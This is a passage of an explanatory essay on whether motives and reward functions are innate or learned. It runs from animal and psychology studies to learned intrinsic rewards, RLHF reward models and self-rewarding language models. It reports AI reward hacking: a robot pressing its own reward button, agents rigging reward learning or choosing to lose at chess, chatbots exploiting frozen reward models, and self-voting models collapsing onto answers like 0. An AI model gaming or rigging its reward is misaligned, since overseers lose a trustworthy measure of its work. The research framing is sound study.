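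Prescribed changes can still have bad results. If winning makes a mouse more aggressive, it may start more fights, win more of them and become more aggressive still. Whether this loop keeps escalating depends on limits in the rule, as it did for the synapse in the two-input circuit. Someone else can also control the experiences that trigger the rule. For example, an experimenter can make a mouse more aggressive by repeatedly giving it weak opponents, without touching its brain. A designer who gave a machine rewiring rules would have to consider who could arrange the experiences that trigger them, including the machine itself.

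Even a fixed core might have limited control over what an adult animal does. *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* (Leopold and Averbeck, 2022) proposes that the hypothalamus acts as a tutor early in life. Its drives lead a young animal to explore, play and feed, which trains the telencephalon, including the cortex and the striatum. In adults, the trained circuits direct most behaviour and can override the innate drives. The support for this proposal is mainly anatomical. If it is right, two rats could have identical hypothalamic circuits all their lives and still come to pursue different things.

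## Theories on which motives themselves are learned

If two rats with the same innate circuits can come to pursue different things, their motives may not lie in those circuits. Several psychologists and AI researchers have concluded roughly this, holding that experience gives an agent new motives, not just new ways to satisfy the ones it was born with.

### Motives that outlive the needs they served

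The American psychologist Robert Woodworth distinguished drives, such as hunger, from mechanisms, the learned activities that satisfy them. In *Dynamic Psychology* (1918), he proposed that a mechanism can become a drive. Someone who takes up an activity because of hunger or sex may become interested in the activity itself.

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, developed this idea and named it. For example, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. The longing grew out of his need for food but no longer depends on it. Allport compares such a motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets its nourishment from it. In another example, a mother at first looks after an unwanted baby only because she fears what the neighbours would say. She comes to love the child so much that when he becomes a criminal,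 she stands by him even though the neighbours criticise her for doing so.

A defender of hardwiring would say that the sea and the child have only acquired value, which should fade when innate reward stops. Allport accepts that simple conditioned reflexes soon die out this way, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell unless food sometimes follows. But he thinks many human motives don't, since a single accident or bereavement can leave someone with a lifelong phobia.

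The sailor is weaker evidence for Allport's claim than he seems. In the usual model of learned value, the light loses its value only when it comes on and no sugar follows. Once the sailor becomes a banker, he no longer goes to sea, so he never learns that going to sea has stopped bringing pay, and the model predicts that he will keep valuing it. To test Allport's claim, we would have to send him back to sea many times without pay, and without the company, fresh air and admiration that might also reward him.

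Allport also cites animal experiments, but several of them show only that a habit persisted. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often went on performing it when full. Others kept taking a long route for a time after they had learned a shorter one. Willard Olson put an irritating coating on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, the ears looked normal under a microscope, but the rats still scratched and cleaned themselves very often. In reinforcement-learning terms, the rats in these experiments may have kept a policy without continuing to value anything it achieved. Balleine's well-fed rats, which pressed a lever for food and then didn't collect it, show that this can happen.

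William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few instincts, objected that if mechanisms could become drives, as Woodworth claimed, then practising them should strengthen the drive. Yet people who have walked and dressed themselves for decades don't feel a growing urge to do either. Allport accepts this objection and revises the theory so that a skill motivates behaviour only while it is incomplete. For example, a learner driver is eager to practise, but an experienced driver uses the car to get somewhere. On this view, art, science and love can motivate people for life because nobody ever perfects them.

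This revision makes functional autonomy more plausible but also easier to reconcile with hardwiring. If people enjoy any activity at which they are still improving, they might have an innate reward for improvement. The same innate rule would then lead different people to enjoy different activities.

### Fear that teaches a new habit

The psychologist Neal Miller tested whether an acquired motive could lead an animal to learn something new. In his 1948 experiment, he shocked rats in the white compartment of a box and let them escape into a black one. After he stopped the shocks, the rats kept running. Miller then closed the door between the compartments, which a rat could now open by turning a small wheel. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* describes how the rats learned to turn the wheel without any further shocks. Miller concluded that they had acquired a fear of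 the white compartment, and that this fear could motivate new learning just as hunger can.

This is better evidence of a motive than a persistent habit is, because the rats had never turned the wheel to escape a shock. But a fixed reward function can also explain it. Suppose the rat has learned a value of −1 for the white compartment and 0 for the black one. When the door opens and the rat runs through, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1. The rat learns as much from reaching the black compartment as the animal in the sugar example learned from its first drop of sugar, even though the reward signal is zero throughout.

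On this account, the fear should fade over trials without a shock, and the relief of escaping should shrink with it. Real fears can last much longer, partly because an animal that leaves at once, as the robot Darwin V does, never finds out whether the danger has gone.

It is also uncertain how much of the rats' fear was learned. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* compared rats that escaped from white to black with rats that escaped from black to white. After the shocks stopped, the rats escaping from white ran faster and took nearly twice as many trials to stop running. The experimenters suggest that the link between white and danger may be partly innate. Attempts to create a similar acquired drive from hunger have been much less successful, so Miller's result may apply more to fear than to motives in general.

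Miller originally explained reward as the reduction of a drive, in this case fear. His own laboratory later showed that drive reduction couldn't explain all reward. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Neal Elgar Miller*, rats would work for brain stimulation that made them behave as if they were hungry.

A decisive test of functional autonomy would have to combine the strengths of these experiments. An experimenter could pair a sound with food for weeks, then play it hundreds of times without food. If the animal still learned to press a new lever that produced only the sound, habit could not explain the result. A second group would need to hear the sound equally often but never with food, in case animals simply like making things happen.

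Even then, a permanent motive would be hard to distinguish from one that fades slowly. The experimenter would have to measure how the motive's strength changes over thousands of trials. If it levelled off well above zero, and above its level in the second group, that would be evidence against the theory of fading values. If it kept falling, Allport could still be right that some motives outlive their original purpose by decades, but they would depend on innate reward.

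### When reaching a goal is the reward

Acquired drives take time to develop, but people can adopt a new goal in seconds. A child who decides to build a tower of 12 bricks is pleased when the twelfth brick stays up, although no one has rewarded her for stacking 12 bricks before.

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) built a computational model around such goals. In their account, a goal links an emotionally important outcome, a way of perceiving progress towards it, and a plan of action. The brain weighs costs and benefits carefully while selecting a goal. Once it has adopted one, progress towards the goal releases dopamine and reinforces the actions that produced the progress, even if the goal is hardly worth achieving. O'Reilly and colleagues use this difference to explain why people who agonise over which task to start next can then spend hours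 playing solitaire.

We can write a simple version of the second phase as

r = u + k × (distance before − distance now)

where u is innate reward, distance is how far the agent is from its goal, and k is how much it cares about progress. A player who has to sort 52 cards and gets 0.1 for each card in place earns 5.2 by the end. If she takes a card out again, she loses 0.1, so she can't collect endless reward by moving one card back and forth. But if the brain rewarded progress without penalising setbacks, she could. Anyone who builds a machine with this kind of motivation has to get that detail right.

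O'Reilly and colleagues start largely from everyday observations, which they admit are anecdotal, but older experiments support part of their account. Allport describes studies in which people returned to tasks an experimenter had interrupted, even against considerable opposition, and found trivial tasks almost haunting until they finished them. He thinks completing the task becomes a "quasi-need" of its own, and that explaining it requires no deeper need for rivalry or self-assertion.

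However, the rule that progress is rewarding could itself be innate. The goal would then be an input to a fixed reward circuit, as hunger is in the rule μ × r. O'Reilly and colleagues also tie goals to outcomes that already matter emotionally, which gives innate rewards a role in choosing goals. A defender of hardwiring can accept most of this, but still has to explain how a person comes to have one goal and not another. Molinaro and Collins (2023) point out in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that theories of learning often take the goal as given. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues explore the possibility that people choose goals partly by how much they expect to learn from pursuing them.

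### Learning from meaningless pictures

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, tested whether an arbitrary goal can replace a reward. They told participants which abstract fractal picture to aim for. Participants saw each picture only once, and the pictures had no earlier link with money, food or praise. People still learned which actions produced the right pictures, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in regions rich in dopamine. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold goals in mind, seemed to shape those signals.

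The brain scans are limited evidence because they measure blood flow, not dopamine. Even a perfect measure of the dopamine signal would not show that the picture was a reward, because the prediction error rises whether the picture increases the reward itself or the predicted value of what comes next. Participants may have expected to feel competent or please the experimenter, and the picture showed that they were succeeding.

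In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, Molinaro and Collins compared pictures with points as feedback for correct answers. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, participants first saw two fractals labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct answer produced the goal fractal without its label.

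| Goal pictures | Participants | Correct answers with points | Correct answers with goal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same pair throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

The participants clearly learned from the pictures, though less efficiently than from points. They also had to press a separate key whenever they received a point or the goal picture, and they did so very accurately, so failure to recognise the goal explains little of the difference. When the pair of pictures was new on every trial, they had to remember the goal while also learning about the keys. When the pair was fixed, they came to like the goal picture more than the other one, although both were meaningless at first.

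Participants might also have used the pictures only as information. They could have learned from a picture that they had pressed the right key, and remembered the key, without finding the picture rewarding. The brain scans and the growing preference for the goal picture count against this explanation, but neither rules it out.

### How a goal becomes easier to recognise

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, asked why learning improves when goals stay the same. They suggest that people initially hold each goal in working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. If the goals have something in common, people may replace them with a simple rule, such as "purple is good". The rule can then move into long-term memory, leaving more working memory for learning which keys to press.

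In the first of six experiments, each block used between one and four pairs of goal and non-goal fractals. The 54 participants learned less well in blocks with more pairs, although only one pair mattered on any trial and they saw it labelled just beforehand. Even with a single pair, they did slightly worse than with points.

More pairs might simply have caused more confusion, so the second experiment kept the number of pictures the same and changed the rule for identifying goals. Each block had eight figures, which varied in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In the easy blocks, a single feature, such as being filled in, identified all the goals. In the hard blocks, participants had to consider all three features. The 51 participants learned the keys better in the easy blocks, by somewhere between 3 and 13 percentage points. They also recognised goal figures better in those blocks,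 but the advantage in learning the keys remained after Molinaro and Collins accounted for recognition errors on the previous trial with the same image.

This suggests that people had learned a rule for what counts as success without being asked to look for one. In other experiments, showing the goal pictures more often didn't improve learning by itself, and people learned worse when the same picture was a goal on some trials and a non-goal on others. People tended to learn better in conditions where they were quicker to collect the right pictures. Molinaro and Collins note that this is only a correlation, because people who have learned the keys well may be quicker to collect a picture they already expect. They also don't yet have a formal model of how the rule moves into long-term memory, and all their participants were university students.

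It is tempting to conclude that these students had learned a new reward function. In one sense they had, because the rule turned a picture into a signal that trained their choices. But a fixed circuit could produce the same behaviour by rewarding any match between what a person sees and what she is aiming for:

r = 1 if the outcome matches the goal, and 0 otherwise

This rule never needs to change, however often the goal does. When the goal changes on every trial, the brain probably doesn't have to rewire its reward circuit each time. A change in the activity of prefrontal neurons would be enough, just as a change in bodily state was enough to make salt attractive to a rat.

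Learning matters more once a rule such as "purple is good" is in long-term memory. If the rule feeds the reward circuit directly, the circuit has a learned input, which strict hardwiring rules out. A defender of hardwiring might call the rule a prediction that purple pictures mean success. An experimenter could test this by telling participants that the task is over and that purple no longer counts. If purple pictures could still train participants to make new key presses, and kept doing so for weeks, the rule would function less like a prediction and more like a new reward.

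### Reward as a trainer

Some AI researchers question whether an agent's motives have to represent reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, did so in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which mainly concerns policy-gradient methods. In these methods, a program adjusts a neural network after each attempt according to the reward that followed. The reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to occur again. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent or want reward.

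Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the movements of its arm, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button updates its network, it could press the button itself, but it has never learned to care about updates. If its motives concern rubbish, it may not want to turn itself into a button-presser.

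This resembles Byrnes's explanation of why he doesn't crave cocaine. Turner's argument leaves open the possibility that some learners will want reward. If a robot had pressed the button by accident early in training, the reward would have strengthened button-pressing. An agent that learns many tasks might also discover that reward is the one thing they have in common. A planner that scores possible futures with a learned model of its reward function is a different kind of agent, because it represents reward when it chooses.

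Quintin Pope and Turner applied the idea to people in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They assume that genes supply fairly crude reward circuits and most of the brain learns from scratch. When a baby tastes juice, a reward circuit strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing just before, such as reaching for something that looked like juice. At first this produces only simple reflexes. As the child's understanding grows, these become a "shard", a set of learned computations that becomes active in certain situations and favours plans that lead to juice. Other shards might favour plans that lead to friends or winning games, and the child's behaviour depends on how the shards compete and combine.

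On this theory, an agent's motives can change even if its reward circuit is fixed, because they depend on its history as well as on what the circuit rewards. Suppose we train two simulated mice with the same permanent rule, which gives a reward of 1 for cheese and 0 for everything else. The first mouse always finds its cheese in the top right corner of a maze, while the second finds it in a different place each time. The first may learn to head for the corner, and the second may learn to look for cheese. Both motives earn full reward in training, so the circuit rewards them equally.

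A real neural network has shown a mixture of the two. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that had learned to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to cheese near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in those channels. They did this without changing the reward function, which plays no role once training is over.

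This is good evidence that a trained network can contain motives that differ from what its reward function rewards. It is weaker evidence about animals, because their reward circuits keep training them throughout life. A mouse that kept finding a corner empty would probably stop going there, but how quickly depends on the learning rule.

Suppose a mouse's tendency to visit a corner changes by 0.1 × r after each visit, where the reward r is 1 if the mouse finds cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Finding cheese strengthens the tendency by 0.1, but finding the corner empty leaves it unchanged. The tendency weakens only relative to a rival one, when the mouse finds cheese elsewhere. Many learning methods avoid this problem by subtracting the expected reward from r. If the mouse expected 0.8, an empty corner changes the tendency by 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.08.

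A defender of hardwiring can therefore reply that reward still controls the agent's motives as long as it keeps training the network. That seems right for motives whose results the agent experiences often, but less convincing for motives that lead the agent to avoid the experiences that would change them, as a strong aversion to parties might.

### Many concepts that hold one another steady

Richard Loosemore locates motivation in an even larger number of learned parts. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he considers the fear that a machine with the goal of making people happy would force everyone onto a drug that does so. He thinks this fear assumes that the machine reasons logically from one written goal and acts on whatever conclusion it reaches. He prefers a design in which very many simple elements adjust to one another until they fit together as well as they can. Each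 link between them is a weak constraint, which the system can violate, although a violation makes the overall fit worse.

In such a machine, "happiness" would be linked to consent, conversation, health, and thousands of other concepts. A plan to drug people against their will might satisfy one narrow definition of happiness, but it would conflict with many of these other concepts. No single concept would have enough influence to make the machine adopt the plan.

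Many concepts voting on a plan might judge it more reliably than one would. Suppose 101 concepts vote, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1 in 77,000. But if they all learned from the same misleading source, they may all make the same mistake, which would return the chance to 30%.

The same applies to slow changes in the values that the concepts assign. Suppose 100 concepts each assign honesty a value of 1, and each value regularly moves a little towards the group's average. If one value suddenly changes to −1, the average falls only to 0.98, and the averaging gradually brings the changed value back to that level. If experience instead lowers every value by 0.02, the average also falls to 0.98, but averaging can't reverse the change because all the values are still equal. After 50 such changes, the machine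 would no longer value honesty. Such a network is much better at resisting a sudden change in one concept than a gradual change in all of them.

Loosemore's argument is mostly theoretical, and nobody has shown that a capable machine of this kind keeps its motives over a long period. Some research that Allport cites suggests that human interests spread across many concepts. People with strong artistic interests respond faster to words connected with art, notice more items about art in newspapers, care more about clothes, and give more weight to aesthetic qualities when they judge other people. These findings show that a value can have wide effects, which Loosemore's proposal requires, but not that the affected concepts help keep the value stable.

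Loosemore's proposal doesn't escape the regress argument. If the concepts only adjust to one another, they could settle on cruelty as stably as on kindness, so something else has to favour one over the other at the start. But once enough concepts carry value, they might preserve a motive after its original source is gone, which is close to what Allport meant by functional autonomy.

### What each theory denies

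Shard theory is the easiest to reconcile with a hardwired reward circuit, because Pope and Turner assume one. But they deny that motivation lies in that circuit. If they are right, freezing every synapse in a child's reward circuit would not determine what the child will want as an adult.

Miller's experiment is consistent with both claims. A fixed circuit that makes shocks painful and a learned value for the white compartment together explain the new habit. Allport goes further, because he thinks adult motives can continue without any support from the original needs. He wasn't writing about reward circuits, and his theory would be true if those circuits stayed the same for life but no longer influenced the motives they had helped to create. It would also be true if the circuits had learned to respond to the sea or to a well-made chair. His examples don't show which of these happens.

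Research on goal-dependent reward comes closest to challenging the idea that the reward circuit itself is hardwired, since the experiments suggest that a learned rule can supply the signal that trains people's choices. Whether this contradicts hardwiring depends on what counts as part of the circuit. If the circuit is only the part that registers a match with the current goal, it could be innate and unchanging. But it would then place almost no limit on what a person could find rewarding, so we would learn very little about her motives from knowing that it was hardwired.

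Loosemore's proposal makes it harder to separate motives from learned knowledge, because his machine need not have a separate reward circuit. The concepts that represent the world also help to evaluate plans, so a designer who wanted to stop the machine's motives from changing would also have to stop much of its knowledge from changing.

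## Machines whose reward function is itself learned

Engineers have built many agents whose reward functions are learned, so the hardwiring argument can be tested in practice. According to that argument, if a reward circuit can be trained, reward can rise with no gain in the world, and the agent loses its standard for telling good learning from bad. Some of these agents do fail this way, but others get better at their tasks, and a few also get better at judging their own work. The outcome depends mostly on what trains the reward function, and on whether that training happens before the agent starts to learn, between stages of its learning, or continuously.

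### A search across many lives

Singh and colleagues treat evolution as a search for good reward functions. A fitness function F gives each complete life a score, such as the number of meals the agent ate. To test a reward function r, the searcher lets simulated agents learn from it in many different environments and averages their fitness. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

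r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent never sees F and learns only from r. The outer search finds a reward function that suits many lives, while each agent searches for the values and policy that suit its own life.

The obvious candidate is a function that rewards fitness directly, with a point for every meal. The optimal function can't do worse than this, because the search includes it. Singh and colleagues tested whether another function could do better. They put an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners, and changed which corners held the boxes from one lifetime to the next. To eat, the agent had to find a closed box, open it, and eat the prey inside on the next step, before it escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step.

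In the harder version of the experiment, a life lasted 20,000 steps, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions.

| Situation | Best reward function | Best function that rewards only eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box just opening | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other situation | −0.05 | −0.01 |

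Under the best reward function, opening a box briefly relieves the discomfort of hunger, even when the box is empty. The agent therefore opens the boxes in play during the first half of its life and learns the way to them, so it is ready when the food appears. It also runs back and forth between the two boxes, which is usually quicker than waiting for one to close. Agents that were rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside a single box and ate less over their lives.

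Under some of the other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. The outer search rejected those functions for rewarding the wrong thing, since F counted only meals.

This experiment is consistent with hardwiring, since Singh and colleagues describe the rewards they found as primary rewards, fixed from the start of life. But they show that a good reward function can differ from the goal it serves, and that a search can find one a designer might not think of.

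Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, accept the regress argument that at least one motivation system can't be learned. They simulated populations of 60 agents, some of which had two neural networks. One network chose actions, and the other turned the resulting situation into a reward signal that trained the first. Evolution could change the second network between generations, but its weights stayed fixed during each agent's life. The agents received no information about their fitness, so learning could help them only if evolution had made the reward signal useful.

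Whether learning helped depended on the agents' world. In one world, where good situations were fairly easy to recognise but the right action was harder to find, agents that learned in this way had an average fitness of 0.63 after 200 generations, against 0.44 for comparable agents whose actions were innate. In another world, where the right action was easier to find, the learners had no advantage (0.63 against 0.69).

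Even in the first world, the correlation between the reward signal and fitness was only slightly above 0.7. Batali and Grundy found that some of the distortions helped, for example by encouraging strategies that worked well in that world. An innate reward function can therefore be quite an inaccurate measure of fitness and still guide learning well.

### Adjusting the reward while the agent learns

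Testing thousands of reward functions is slow. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used calculus instead. Their agents, which played Atari games or controlled simulated bodies, learned from the task's own score plus a learned intrinsic reward. The algorithm adjusted the intrinsic reward in the direction that would make the agent's learning raise the task's score.

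For the agent with the boxes, let η be the reward for opening a box, and let θ be the agent's tendency to open one. The rule is roughly

change in η ∝ (effect of η on θ) × (effect of θ on meals)

Suppose a slightly higher η would lead the agent to open ten more boxes, and each would bring half a meal on average. The algorithm then calculates an expected gain of five meals and raises η. If the agent already opens boxes so often that it has no time to eat, opening more would mean fewer meals, so the algorithm lowers η.

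Gradient ascent caused runaway growth in the two-input circuit because it adjusted each weight based only on how that weight affected the reward signal. This method instead follows the gradient of the number of meals, so the intrinsic reward can't grow without limit just by producing more of itself.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extends the method to whole lifetimes. Each life begins with a new task and a randomly initialised policy. The policy learns from the intrinsic reward, while the algorithm adjusts the reward function according to its effect on the agent's score over the rest of that life. Since every policy starts from scratch, the reward function has to help untrained policies learn.

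The reward that trains these agents changes while they learn, so a trainable reward doesn't have to ruin an agent. But the algorithm never changes how the task is scored, so there is still a fixed standard one level above the reward. Evolution can apply such a standard between lives, but an algorithm that corrects the reward during a life needs access to the standard during that life. An animal can't measure its own reproductive success in time to correct its tastes, so it would need an innate substitute, such as the sugar animal's gut sensor.

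### Reward learned from people

For many tasks, nobody can write down a score at all. There is no formula for a helpful answer, so developers of chatbots usually collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number R, and a standard formula turns the difference into a prediction:

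probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they usually choose B, training lowers R(A) and raises R(B). After many such comparisons, the model can score answers that nobody has judged. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how the model then acts as the environment in which the chatbot learns. A penalty usually discourages the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour.

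*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) says that the standard method freezes the reward model before the chatbot starts to learn from it. This is a sensible precaution, because the chatbot's training provides no new information about what people want. If the reward model changed in whatever way raised the chatbot's score, it would just give higher scores to the same answers.

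A frozen reward model also keeps its mistakes, and a chatbot that trains against it for long enough may learn to exploit them. To correct them, developers can collect human judgements of the chatbot's new answers, fit the reward model again, and resume training. This resembles Welch's proposal to freeze a learned reward system, except that developers update the system at intervals and people supply the corrections.

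### An agent that chooses its own lessons

The household robot could prompt its owner to say "tea" and so influence which reward function it learned. Armstrong and colleagues give exact conditions for the two properties meant to prevent this. Their learning process takes a complete history of actions and observations and assigns a probability to each possible reward function.

A reward-learning process is unriggable if the agent's expected reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

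In their main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of the first parent it asks. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and gives 10 points, while the doctor's gives 1. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it chooses the easier reward function by asking its mother.

The child would ask its mother even if doing so lost it a point under both reward functions, since it would still end up with 9 points instead of 1. Yet asking its father would be better under either reward function taken separately, because a banker would have 10 points instead of 9, and a doctor 1 instead of 0.

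Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid, with the mother two squares away in one direction and the father one square away in the other. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. Ordinary learners adopted the answer of whichever parent they asked first. "Counterfactual" learners used the answer the mother would have given if they had gone straight to her.

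| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Correct score | Counterfactual learner | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Fetches the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

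When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoids asking, because asking would leave it with a reward function that ignores money. Until it asks, it gives each career half the weight, so it values the money at 5, minus 0.1 for the move.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because the agent has a one-half chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. The agent still does badly, because it can ask the convenient parent instead of the right one. Armstrong and colleagues give a more extreme example in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win is still one half, so this process is also unriggable. The agent will make the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

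Their remedy is to base the reward on something the agent can't affect. An agent that must maximise whatever reward function is put in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put that in. Writing its own gains the agent nothing if it must instead maximise the function someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

An agent can still learn its reward function, as long as designers protect the evidence it learns from. That can be difficult in practice. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must also decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

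### Models that judge their own answers

Yuan and colleagues relied on human input only in the first stage of training. They argued that a frozen reward model limits a chatbot to the quality of its human data, and wanted the reward model to improve along with the chatbot. They first trained the language model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers, which they had checked against human rankings.

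The model then wrote four answers to each new question and graded each one out of five. Yuan and colleagues trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, then repeated the process with the improved model writing and grading the answers.

| Measure | Human examples only | After one round of self-judging | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
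| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The rise in agreement with human rankings matters most for the hardwiring argument, because it means that training changed the reward function and made it slightly more accurate without any new human judgements. The gain in answer quality is harder to interpret, because another language model picked the winning answers, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 questions themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found a similar trend.

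They ran only two rounds of self-judging and left open whether the model might learn to exploit its own grading. The method also helped little with mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve on this by having the model judge each step of its reasoning. It also describes another successor, in which the model judges its own judgements as well.

### When agreement becomes the goal

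For questions with short answers, a simpler method is to take a vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) has the model solve each problem several times, treats its most common answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that agree with it. The votes change as the model changes.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the model towards the answer it was already most likely to give, until it gives that answer every time. The model improves if the answer is right, but if the answer is wrong, the model becomes certain of a mistake and still earns the maximum reward.

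*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a paper on theoretical guarantees for such training, describes a related method in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. In the simplest form of the method, each round of training squares the odds between two answers. If a model starts at 60% for one answer and 40% for another, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Three rounds raise them to 2.25, then about 5.1, then about 25.6, so the model ends up giving the first answer 96% of the time, whether or not that answer is correct.

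Voting can also reward an answer that has nothing to do with the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained with this reward on science problems for 846 steps. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in water to make a solution, it worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a problem about the speed of a wheel, then answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so it received full reward.

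This is a very clear case of reward rising with no gain in the world, yet the rule that produced the reward, "1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 otherwise", never changed. Hardwiring the rule would not have helped, because the model supplies both the answers and the standard for marking them.

A reward that depends on learned parts of an agent isn't always self-confirming like this. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis discuss Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed form of curiosity, which rewards an agent for improving its predictions. The world determines whether a prediction was right, and the reward stops when there is nothing left to improve.

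Collapse seems common when no outside check remains. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares several ways of rewarding a model from its own outputs. At first, voting matched or beat training with the correct answers on three benchmarks. Performance later fell in every setting tested, and even the most stable runs collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also found that all such methods eventually collapsed. The model with the weakest reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B, got worse from the start.

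A bonus for varied answers may prevent the model from settling on one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small language model on 64 multiple-choice questions with a voting reward. Every run collapsed when the bonus was a fifth below a predicted threshold, and none did when it was about a fifth or a quarter above. This was a very small test, and a bonus for variety doesn't indicate which answer is right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when training without correct answers works, and that some reported gains may come from contaminated tests or from rewards that have little to do with the task.

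### How good the judge must be at the start

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate a self-judging model has to be. They compared its verdicts on its own answers with those of an outside judge, GPT-5, which also measured the quality of the answers. They then reversed some of the model's correct verdicts and tracked the effect over three rounds of training. In the main experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer safely.

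| Agreement with the outside judge at the start | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (verdicts left alone) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

When its verdicts were left alone, the model also became a better judge, and its agreement with GPT-5 rose to 91.1%. When agreement was below about 80%, the model's mistakes did more harm than its correct verdicts did good. Another model had a different threshold, and Zhu and colleagues found that even changing the training questions could cause a collapse. GPT-5 makes mistakes too, so agreement with it isn't quite the same as accuracy.

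Another experiment separated the harm of bad verdicts from the harm of letting the judge keep learning. Two copies of the model received the same first update, then one kept learning as a judge while the other used a frozen judge. When the initial agreement was 72.1%, quality fell by another 12.8 points with the learning judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one. When it was 17.0%, quality fell by another 48.8 points with the learning judge and by 6.0 with the frozen one.

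This is some of the best evidence for freezing a reward function. A learning judge can amplify its own errors, because training on bad verdicts makes the next verdicts worse. But the frozen judge had learned its standards, and freezing it would also have prevented the improvement in the undisturbed model. As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest identifying the changes that would most affect the model's judgements and removing them from each update, so that the model can keep learning to answer without disturbing its judgement so much.

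### What the stable versions keep outside

Several recent systems learn part of their reward function but keep some check that the agent can't change. *SPARK* (2025) trains one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. A program checks the model's answers, and the model learns to judge from these graded attempts. *SPARK* reports that better judgement improves reasoning and vice versa.

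*EvoLM* (2026) trains a model to write the criteria for grading each answer, alongside the model that writes the answers. A separate judge with fixed weights applies the criteria. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes PRIME, a method that keeps updating its rewards for small parts of an answer and combines them with a reward for the final outcome.

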